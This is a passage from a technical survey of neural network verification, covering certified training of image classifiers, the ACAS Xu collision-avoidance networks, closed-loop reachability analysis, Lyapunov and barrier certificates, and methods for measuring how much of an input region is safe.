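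AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, works on the output probabilities instead. It replaces L_adv in the MTL-IBP formula with a measure of how much the student's probabilities under attack differ from the teacher's on the clean image. They prove that this is equivalent to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as the labels. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.5, the gradient on the cat score is −0.2, compared with −0.5 for a plain "cat" label. Training therefore pushes the student less strongly toward certainty on images where the teacher's prediction is uncertain.

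### Networks with a built-in certificate

Another approach changes the architecture so that a certificate needs no search. A function is 1-Lipschitz in L-infinity if its output never changes by more than the largest change to any input. Suppose every class score has this property. When each input moves by at most ε, the score of the right class can fall by at most ε and any other score can rise by at most ε. The prediction therefore stays the same whenever

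margin > 2ε,

where the margin is the right class's lead over the runner-up. If the scores are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30, the margin is 0.10 and the prediction is safe at every radius below 0.05, or about 12.7/255. One ordinary run of the network gives this radius. The true safe radius may be larger, because the scores need not change as fast as the limit allows.

L-infinity-distance nets, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, get this property from their neurons. Each neuron computes

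‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between any input and the corresponding weight, plus a bias. By the triangle inequality, moving x by at most ε in every coordinate changes this distance by at most ε. The next layer receives inputs that have moved by at most ε, so the same limit holds at any depth.

Such neurons are hard to train because the output depends only on the coordinate with the largest difference, so the gradient is zero for the weights for all other coordinates. One remedy is to start with a p-norm, which involves every coordinate, and raise p during training until the p-norm approaches the L-infinity norm.

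SortNet, from 2022, uses a more flexible neuron that sorts the absolute differences by size and takes their weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest difference gives the distance neuron. SortNet's neuron is still 1-Lipschitz because sorting two lists never increases the largest gap between corresponding entries. De Palma calls SortNet the best-performing network of this kind.

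### Bounds from two corners

Mixed-monotone networks use a different restriction. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as a difference Φ = Φ₊ − Φ₋. Neither part ever decreases when an input increases, because all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. On a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, the output must lie between

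Φ₊(a) − Φ₋(b) and Φ₊(b) − Φ₋(a).

Evaluating both parts at the two corners gives these bounds. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the same bounds on such a network, but took about ten times as long in the reported tests.

How tight the bounds are depends on how the network splits the function between its two parts. Fingerhut and colleagues illustrate this with 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2, where the true output lies between 0 and 1. Choosing Φ₊ = x and Φ₋ = 2·ReLU(x − 1) gives bounds of −2 and 2. Choosing Φ₊ = min(x, 1) and Φ₋ = ReLU(x − 1) gives −1 and 1. No other choice gives narrower bounds, because their width is at least the total distance the function moves up and down, which here is 1 + 1 = 2.

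The training loss includes the width of the bounds, multiplied by a factor β. On a wavy function of one input, the bounds of a three-layer network were on average 1.82 times as wide as the sampled output range when β was 0. With β = 0.01 they were 1.02 times as wide, and the fit was just as good. The fit worsened only when β reached 0.2. On a model of two connected water tanks, β = 1 reduced R², the share of variance that the network explains, from 0.9999 to 0.865.

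The design is most useful for large boxes. Fingerhut and colleagues compared its bounds with zonotope bounds on an ordinary network as they increased the radius from small values. The design's bounds became tighter than the zonotope bounds at a median radius of 1.00 with three layers and 0.04 with eight. With two layers, they did not become tighter at any radius tried.

For their eight-layer networks, the width of the mixed-monotone bounds divided by the radius fell from 1.448 to 1.219 as the radius grew a hundredfold, so the bounds grew slightly more slowly than the box. For zonotopes, the same ratio grew by a factor of twelve. However, this ratio compares the bounds with the radius, not the true output range. On a large box, a wavy function can rise and fall many times within a narrow range, and mixed-monotone bounds must be wide enough to cover all those rises and falls added together.

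The bounds also stayed tight as the number of inputs grew. At radius 0.5 with 20 inputs, they were 1.07 times as wide as the sampled range, compared with 1.77 times for zonotopes. At 100 inputs, the reported gap is far larger (1.17 against 360), but at least one of the ordinary networks fitted the data poorly, and Fingerhut and colleagues exclude such cases from their own comparisons.

All these experiments predict numbers from functions and small physical systems. They don't show how much accuracy the restriction would cost on photographs.

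### Current accuracy figures

The table shows standard and certified accuracy for image classifiers that use CNN-7, a convolutional network with seven layers, or a wider version of it. The MTL-IBP figures are for the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe in the 2026 verification competition. The CC-IBP and CC-Dist figures are De Palma's averages over six training runs. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

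| Dataset and radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, wide network | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 63.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, wide network | 57.74% | 34.60% |
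| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 34.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 41.21% | 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, wide network | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 26.45% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41% | 13.56% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 14.12% |

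When the radius increases from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard MTL-IBP network loses 26 points of standard accuracy and 31 points of certified accuracy. At the larger radius, it misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images, and a verifier can certify only about a third of all images.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness, because the verifier sometimes runs out of time. If every undecided image at 2/255 were robust, the standard network would reach 72.6% and the wide one 74.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. At 8/255 the verifier rarely timed out, so the standard network's true robustness is at most 36.8%.

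Distillation from a teacher helps mainly at small radii. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, CC-Dist improved both standard and certified accuracy over CC-IBP by more than the variation between training runs. At 8/255, it raised standard accuracy by about one percentage point and left certified accuracy essentially unchanged. De Palma also added teachers to SABR and MTL-IBP but found no significant gain for either at 8/255.

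Melis and colleagues report that their way of using the teacher gave certified accuracy up to 5.40 points higher than distillation from internal activations when they tested both in the same setup.

De Palma says it is well known that Lipschitz-based networks are superior at a radius of 8/255, and suspects that ReLU networks have "fundamental limitations" there. If they do, the 2020 theorem by Baader, Mirman and Vechev suggests that the cause is the size of the network needed or the difficulty of finding it by training, not what ReLU networks can compute.

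### Problems with the comparisons

Most papers report one standard accuracy and one certified accuracy for each method. Kaulen and colleagues argue that this can mislead, because every method has settings that trade one accuracy for the other. For example, one of the two MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 has better standard accuracy, while the other has better certified accuracy.

They instead compared Pareto fronts. A result is on a method's Pareto front if every other setting that improves one accuracy lowers the other. For each method and benchmark, they ran an automated search with 300 trials and used α,β-CROWN to verify the best settings.

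The search showed that several methods had been poorly tuned in earlier papers. At a radius of 2/255, CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, gained nearly six points of standard accuracy over its best published results, and SABR gained more than one point in both standard and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points in both.

At 8/255, by contrast, every method Kaulen and colleagues tested contributed to the combined front, including plain IBP training, which was among the best when standard accuracy mattered most. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled since the first IBP methods, and they urge researchers to focus there. Their study covers only IBP-based training, so it doesn't measure progress on Lipschitz networks.

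Their second criticism, which applies to nearly all published figures, is that researchers commonly choose settings using results on the test set, which should be kept for the final evaluation. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main study so that they could compare results with earlier work. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning, and every front became worse at both radii. Part of that drop may come from having fewer images to train on, but small differences between published methods deserve little trust.

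Cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged, so fair comparisons can be made in less time. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Because De Palma's teachers and students share an architecture, comparing them helps separate the accuracy lost to robustness from the accuracy lost to verifiability. As the radius increased from 2/255 to 8/255, the teachers' standard accuracy fell from 88.2% to 78.2%, although they did not have to be verifiable. The students' accuracy fell from 81.6% to 55.1%, so the gap grew from about 7 points to 23.

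The teacher at 8/255 also withstood AutoAttack on 41.6% of images, compared with 36.8% for the student. Attacks can miss violations, so the teacher's true robustness may be lower. Even so, most of what the student lost at this radius seems to come from requiring it to be verifiable, at least with this training method.

In 2020, Yang and colleagues measured the L-infinity distances between images of different classes in standard datasets, which bear on whether any classifier could avoid the loss. On CIFAR-10, even the closest pair was more than 2 × 8/255 apart, so boxes of radius 8/255 around images of different classes don't overlap.

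Some classifier is therefore both accurate and robust on those images. For instance, a classifier can score each class as minus the L-infinity distance from the input to the nearest known image of that class, which makes the scores 1-Lipschitz. At a known image, the right class scores 0 and every other class scores minus its distance from that image. The margin rule then guarantees a radius of half the distance to the nearest image of another class. But this classifier has only memorised the images, and its guarantee doesn't make it accurate on new ones.

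The best-known argument for an inherent trade-off, which Tsipras and colleagues published in 2019, uses an artificial dataset. In one version, each example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that equals the label 90% of the time. It also has 1,000 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.1 times the label. Averaging the weak features predicts the label with about 99.9% accuracy.

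An attacker with ε = 0.2 can shift every weak feature so that its mean matches the opposite label, but can barely change the strong feature. An attacked example with label +1 then usually looks like a rare example with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that is 99% accurate on normal data must get most of those rare examples right, so it gets most of the attacked ones wrong. Its accuracy under attack is at most 9%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 90% accurate with or without the attack.

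The trade-off is therefore unavoidable for this dataset, whatever the network or training method. It doesn't follow that photographs have the same structure.

The same example also shows a limit of distance measurements. Two random examples with different labels almost always differ by more than 0.4 in at least one of the 1,000 weak features (the chance that they don't is below 10^−600). Judging by measured distances, accuracy and robustness would therefore seem compatible at ε = 0.2, even though no classifier can achieve both on new data.

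Human vision is better evidence that photographs allow both. People still recognise most objects after every colour value has moved by up to 8/255, so the changed images still contain the information needed to classify them. A large inherent loss at this radius is therefore unlikely, but this doesn't show whether a network can learn to use that information from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or whether a verifier could certify such a network.

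## Verifying a controller over its whole operating range

A controller often has only a few inputs, such as distances, angles and speeds. This lets a verifier split the input region into small boxes along every axis, so some proofs can cover every possible sensor reading.

### Why a few inputs make such a difference

With few inputs, input splitting produces a manageable number of boxes, and each cut tightens the bounds noticeably. For example, if a neuron gives equal weight to five inputs, halving the range of one narrows the neuron's interval by 10%.

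Network size matters less. In TLLVerifyBench, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, the networks have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, although many of the weights are zero. Each specification covers all inputs with both values between −2 and 2. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each decided all 32 instances.

Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of inputs. Another benchmark, LinearizeNN, concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. A second network, placed in front of the controller, generates each image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands, and several tools decided all 60 instances. However, these proofs cover only the images that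 the second network can generate.

### ACAS Xu and its properties

The best-known controller in this field is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It outputs advice on whether the aircraft (the "ownship") should turn to avoid another (the "intruder"). The original design stored this advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and there was concern about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

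The system uses seven quantities. Two determine which network it runs: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which is rounded to one of nine values. The other five are that network's inputs. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

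Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship. The table compares the property's input region with the full range of each input.

| Input | Full range | Range in property 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | 55,947.691 ft or more |
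| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π | Full range |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π | Full range |
| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 1,145 ft/s or more |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 60 ft/s or less |

The property covers an intruder at least 17 kilometres away, in any direction and with any heading. The other three ranges are narrow, so the box contains only about 0.02% of the full input space. Only Property 7 covers the full range of all five inputs. It requires that a single network, used when the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for a long time, never advise a strong turn.

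Such properties are hard to write. Property 2 says that, under the same conditions as property 1, "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. They later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

Other counterexamples revealed real errors. Property 8 requires one of the networks to advise "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn when the previous advisory was weak left and the vertical separation is large. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, found an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

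### Verification times from 2017 to 2026

Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, and repairs these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often settled whether each of the others was active or inactive.

Reluplex worked much better than general-purpose solvers. It solved each of eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three within the four-hour limit, and the other solvers solved at most two each.

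Even so, Reluplex took a long time on properties that cover larger input regions. It proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks in 394,517 seconds, an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. Property 6, which covers a much larger region of a single network's input space, took 50 hours, and Reluplex timed out on property 7.

Katz and colleagues also measured how verification time grows with the size of the box by proving local robustness around five points on one network at several radii. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1. A box ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long, though its volume is 100,000 times as large.

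The 2026 competition tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck decided every instance, verifying 139 and falsifying 47. These instances include property 7, so a verifier can now decide a property over the full input range of an ACAS Xu network in less than two minutes.

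The published results list times by instance number and do not name the property. The first 45 instances probably test property 1, since there is one for each network and all were verified. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each.

Faster hardware explains only part of the improvement. The tool nnenum ran without a GPU and still took at most 78 seconds on each of these 45 instances. SuperSimple, which bounds the output but never splits, decided none of them.

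Robustness over the whole operating range is harder to prove than robustness around a single input. The verifier has to compare every pair of nearby inputs, so it needs two copies of the network with separate inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, that means ten inputs and 600 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues could prove this kind of global robustness only for small networks.

### Why single decisions do not settle the question

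A collision-avoidance system issues a sequence of advisories, and each one affects the situation in which the network chooses the next one. The ten properties constrain the advisory in a given situation, but none of them requires the aircraft to stay apart.

Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and flying towards the ownship. The property covers ownship speeds of at least 980 feet per second and intruder speeds of at least 960. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks tested.

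But at these speeds the aircraft meet in less than a second, and a strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, define a near mid-air collision as a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The network can satisfy property 3 while the aircraft still come much too close. To avoid this, the network would have had to advise a turn several seconds earlier, in a situation that property 3 doesn't cover.

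A sequence of advisories can also be unsafe even when each one looks reasonable. An ownship that flies at 1,000 feet per second and turns strongly left for ten seconds ends up about 2,560 feet to the side of its original path. If the network instead alternates between strong left and strong right every second, the ownship ends up only about 260 feet to the side. Neither sequence contains "clear of conflict", so both satisfy a property that only rules out this advisory.

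In 2022, Bak and Tran found unsafe encounters when they analysed the compressed ACAS Xu networks together with the motion of the aircraft. This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, because Katz and colleagues had left it to future work to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

An alternative is to prove that the network agrees with the original lookup table, which engineers already trust. Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid design in 2021 that checks for agreement one box of the input space at a time. The system can use the network in boxes where a verifier proves that the network's advice is consistent with the table. In the other boxes it falls back on the table, so it only has to store those parts of the table.

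This avoids writing properties by hand, and each check is an ordinary verification problem with few inputs. But the hybrid can be no safer than the table. Also, if the check counts several advisories in a box as consistent, the network may choose between them differently from the table, which could produce a different sequence.

### Following the system through time

Closed-loop verification analyses the controller together with a model of the machine it controls. The usual method, reachability analysis, repeats three steps:

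1. Start with a set that contains every possible current state.
2. Bound the controller's output over that set.
3. Use the model to compute a set that contains every state the system could reach by the next decision, and continue from there.

If none of these sets touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for the time period the analysis covers. If one does, the system may be unsafe, or the set may just be too large and include states the system can't reach.

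The sets can grow quickly because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. Consider a system with one state x, whose next value is x + u, and a controller that outputs u = −x/2. The state halves at every step. But if the verifier tracks only separate ranges for x and u, starting with x between −1 and 1 and u between −1/2 and 1/2, it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, the computed range is about −58 to 58, whereas the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

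Tracking how the control depends on the state, as linear bounds do within a network, avoids this problem. In the example above, a linear bound would give u = −x/2 exactly, so the two terms in x would combine to x/2. CROWN-Reach takes this approach by combining the linear bounds from CROWN with Taylor models, which represent the system's motion as a polynomial in the starting state plus an error interval.

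Sasaki and colleagues include a collision-avoidance example called VerticalCAS in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition for closed-loop systems. It uses nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, to advise the pilot whether to climb or descend. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it. The two aircraft must not be within 100 feet of each other vertically at any of the next ten one-second steps.

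Each advisory allows the pilot some choice of acceleration. The tools tested two simple strategies: always choosing the middle value, and always choosing the value that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach, which tested both, agreed on every result:

| Initial descent rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 ft/s | Verified | Falsified |
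| 25.5 ft/s | Falsified | Falsified |
| 28.5 ft/s | Falsified | Falsified |

At 22.5 feet per second, the result depends on the pilot, but at the two faster rates no network could have satisfied the specification. For example, an ownship descending at 25.5 feet per second might start 129 feet above the intruder. Even if the pilot immediately pulls up at a third of the acceleration of gravity, the most that any advisory allows, the vertical gap is 99.5 feet after two seconds. The failures at the two faster rates therefore come from the choice of starting states.

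The specification also considers only vertical distance, and the aircraft remain horizontally separated for the first 25 seconds. A falsified instance therefore isn't a near mid-air collision.

### What closed-loop tools could prove in 2026

Four tools took part in this competition, which had 12 benchmarks. No controller had more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. All four tools proved within four seconds that a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down. That system has six state variables: the position, speed and acceleration of each car.

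The largest systems had 12 states. One is a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that must reach and hold a given altitude. Its three position coordinates and three velocity components can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while the other six states start at zero. CORA verified the system for this box of starting states in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to divide the box into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with a box one hundredth as wide in each direction.

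The other 12-state system is an airplane whose controller violates its specification. A single trajectory is enough to show the violation, so this result is little evidence of how large a system the tools can prove safe. The largest system with a proof in the competition has 12 states, only six of which are uncertain at the start. The competition included no larger systems, so it doesn't show exactly where the methods stop working.

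The number of states is also a poor guide to difficulty. No tool has solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, which has only four states. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear condition. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but the sets CORA computed grew too large to prove it. JuliaReach could prove safety only when the range of starting velocities was halved.

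Frequent decisions make the analysis harder too. A controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, also a system with four states, acts every 0.02 seconds, so analyzing ten seconds of motion requires bounding the network's output 500 times. CORA verified this controller only after the starting box was shrunk to 40% of its original width in every dimension.

Training can make a controller easier to verify, as it does for image classifiers. One benchmark compares two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

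The result can also depend on when the controller's output is updated in the model. In most of the analyses, the output stays fixed until the controller's next decision, but the tool immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously. Under that assumption, immrax found that a pendulum controller violates its specification, while the other three tools verified the same controller with its output held fixed between decisions.

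### Certificates over a state space

Reachability analysis usually covers a small set of starting states for a limited time. A certificate is a function of the state that can prove a property for all future time by showing that a condition holds at every step. We write F(x) for the state that follows x when the controller is running.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a desired state, called an equilibrium, which we place at x = 0. It is continuous and satisfies three conditions throughout a region:

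- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 for every other state.
- V(F(x)) < V(x) for every state except the equilibrium.

The Lyapunov function V is like a measure of energy that falls at every step, so a system that cannot leave the region must approach the equilibrium. To keep the system inside, engineers usually choose a region of the form V(x) ≤ c that lies within the box they have checked.

A barrier function B proves that a system never becomes unsafe. It satisfies two conditions:

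- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(F(x)) ≥ 0.

A system that starts with B(x) ≥ 0 therefore keeps B(x) ≥ 0 at every step. The second condition is called forward invariance.

The barrier function must also exclude states that are still safe but from which an accident is unavoidable. For a car at distance d from a wall, with speed v and maximum braking a, a suitable function is B = d − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain between the car and the wall if it braked fully to a stop. At 20 metres per second with maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If it is one metre from the wall, B is −24 even though it hasn't crashed yet. The faster descents in VerticalCAS include starting states of this kind.

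To verify these conditions, an engineer joins the controller, a model of the machine and the certificate into one larger network. For a Lyapunov function, this network takes a state x and computes

D(x) = V(x) − V(F(x)).

The specification is that D is positive over the chosen part of the state space. For a barrier function, the network outputs B(x) and B(F(x)), and a counterexample to forward invariance is a state where B(x) ≥ 0 and B(F(x)) < 0. The input region is a box of states, so these are ordinary verification problems even though the certificate covers an unlimited number of steps.

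Proving the Lyapunov condition is difficult near the equilibrium, where D approaches zero. In the earlier example, F(x) = x/2, and we can choose V(x) = |x|, which a network computes as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On a piece from a to b, with a above 0, interval bounds give

D(x) ≥ a − b/2.

This is positive only if b is less than 2a. Covering the range from 0.1 to 1 takes four pieces, and the range from 0.001 to 1 takes ten. No finite number of pieces reaches zero, so verifiers often leave out a small region around the equilibrium, which needs a separate argument.

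LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, avoids the equilibrium in this way. Its controller flies a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions and has six states. Each specification covers a randomly chosen ring of states where V lies between two positive values c1 and c2. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided all 80 instances, verifying 68 and falsifying 12, with an average time limit of about 27 seconds per instance. PyRAT, which decided every ACAS Xu instance, found eight of the 12 counterexamples but verified none of the instances.

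A falsified ring shows only that this function fails as a certificate there, not that the quadrotor would crash. The 68 proofs don't establish stability on their own, because a complete proof must cover every state between the region around the equilibrium and the outer boundary. The benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

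Another benchmark, cersyve, checks safety certificates over an entire bounded state space. Its systems have two to six state variables, and each certificate must respect the safety constraints and be forward invariant. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck decided all 12 instances, verifying six and falsifying six. SuperSimple also falsified six but verified none, so the proofs probably required splitting.

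The benchmark includes two certificates for each control task, one from after initial training and one from after further tuning. The even split between certificates that passed and failed could mean that tuning repaired every faulty one, but Ladner and colleagues do not report which ones failed.

The certificate proofs in these two benchmarks handle systems with up to six dimensions. Covering the whole state space of a 12-state system by input splitting would take far more boxes. The reachability proofs for the 12-state quadrotor avoid much of this growth because they follow only the states the system can reach from a small starting box within five seconds.

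## Measuring how much of a region is safe

A verifier returns "falsified" whether a property fails at one point or nearly everywhere. For example, it returns "falsified" for the property f(x) > 0 of the network f(x) = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) on the box of radius 1.6, although the property holds on about 96.8% of the box. To compare two networks, or to decide whether one is usable with restrictions, an engineer needs to know how large the unsafe part is and where it lies.

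### Counting unsafe inputs

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the share of the region that violates the property. In the example, this rate is about 3.2%. The unsafe part is the strip where x1 is at least 1.5, plus two tiny triangles beside it in the corners of the box.

Marzari and colleagues' exact method uses a complete verifier to check whether any input in a box violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If none violates it, the whole box is safe, and if none satisfies it, the whole box is unsafe. If the box contains both kinds of input, the method halves it and repeats the checks on each half. At the end, it adds up the sizes of the unsafe boxes. The splitting might never end, because a finite number of boxes can't exactly fill a shape with a slanted side, such as a triangle. Marzari and colleagues avoid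 this by treating the inputs as discrete, for instance by rounding them to two decimal places.

Counting a network's counterexamples in a region is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The SAT ReLU networks illustrate why, because each has exactly one counterexample for every assignment that makes its formula true, so counting the counterexamples also counts those assignments. On networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the exact method took more than three hours when the network had two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours when it had five.

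Marzari and colleagues therefore also propose a randomised method, CountingProVe:

1. Sample some violations and cut the box at their median along one axis, so that each half contains roughly half of them.
2. Keep one half, chosen by a coin flip, and repeat until the exact method can finish quickly.
3. Count the violations in the remaining box and double the count once for each cut.
4. Divide the result by a safety factor of 2^β. Repeat the whole procedure t times and keep the smallest estimate.

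Each violation remains after s coin flips with probability 2^(−s), so the doubling gives the right count on average even if the cuts are poor. By Markov's inequality, a single run overestimates the violation rate with probability below 2^(−β), and all t runs do so with probability below 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. Applying the same method to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Each bound holds with at least 99.2% confidence, so both hold with at least 98.4% confidence.

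For five ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2, the method took about four hours per network. It put one network's violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%. Marzari and colleagues suggest ranking networks as one use of the method, but all five intervals contain the range from 2.35% to 3.43%, so they don't show which of these networks is safest.

Plain random sampling would work just as well here. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 13,000 random inputs give an interval as narrow as the one above with 99% confidence, and running a network of 300 neurons on them should take seconds at most.

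### What random samples guarantee

If n independent, uniformly random inputs from the box all pass, we can say with about 95% confidence that the unsafe share of the box is below 3/n. With 10,000 inputs, this limit is 0.03%. The bound follows because, if a share p of the box is unsafe, the chance that all n inputs pass is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which is about 5% at p = 3/n.

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, which makes sampling attractive where proofs are infeasible. But the guarantee covers only the size of the unsafe part, so it doesn't rule out a violation. It also assumes that inputs in deployment are distributed like the samples.

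Even under that assumption, a small unsafe share can matter. The controller that balances a pole on a cart makes 50 decisions per second. If it passed a million random tests, its unsafe share could still be three in a million, or about one unsafe decision every two hours.

The difference between a small share of unsafe inputs and a proof that there are none matters most when an adversary chooses the input. At radius 1.6, random noise makes the two-input network fail about 3.2% of the time, but an attacker can make it fail every time by setting x1 to 1.6. Even without an attacker, failures can be more common than under random noise if a controller's own decisions steer the machine towards the unsafe inputs.

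Some methods use samples inside the verifier. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) estimates the range of each hidden neuron from random inputs and uses these narrower ranges in CROWN-style bounds. It reports radii, certified with at least 99% confidence, up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods. The underlying statistical theorem limits how often further samples fall outside the estimated range, but not how far outside they fall. The paper bounds this distance with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the most extreme samples.

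In high dimensions, however, random samples can be very far from the worst case. For a linear neuron with 3,072 weights of equal magnitude, the range found from 10,000 samples typically covers about 4% of the true range. The larger radii therefore cannot be compared with proven ones, and Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli present their method as a complement to proofs.

### Finding the safe inputs

Knowing which inputs are safe is more useful than knowing how many there are, because a system can then check whether its current input lies in a proven safe region and switch to a backup if it doesn't. This check also protects against an attacker.

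The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, so researchers approximate it from inside or outside. An inner approximation of the safe inputs contains only safe inputs, so its size is a lower bound on how much of the region is safe. An outer approximation of the unsafe inputs also gives a lower bound, because every input in the region outside it is safe. An outer approximation of the safe inputs does not, because it may contain unsafe ones.

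Linear bounds provide such approximations directly. On the box of radius 1.6, CROWN's lower bound for the two-input network is

f ≥ −0.2 − x1.

This bound is positive wherever x1 is below −0.2, so the property holds there. One backward pass proves that about 44% of the box is safe.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) describes INVPROP, an algorithm that repeatedly tightens such an enclosure. We can illustrate it with a simplified version on the same network. Every counterexample has x1 ≥ −0.2, so we can shrink the box to that range and recompute the bounds on the hidden neurons. The new bounds show that every counterexample has x1 ≥ 0.54. Further rounds raise this limit to 0.94, then 1.15, and eventually about 1.39, close to the true value of 1.4. All counterexamples then lie in 6.7% of the original box, so at least 93.3% of it is safe.

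If we start with a box of radius 1.4, four rounds raise the limit to 0.2, 0.94, 1.29 and then 1.45. The last value is outside the box, so the box contains no counterexample. This proves the property without splitting, whereas CROWN alone fails at any radius of 1 or more.

INVPROP applies the same principle to every layer. It gives the output condition a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits. The bounds on early layers then depend on later layers too, so the algorithm must pass over the network several times, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the depth. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested it on an object detector with 167,000 neurons. The extended tool verified 54 of 116 difficult instances, compared with 48 without INVPROP.

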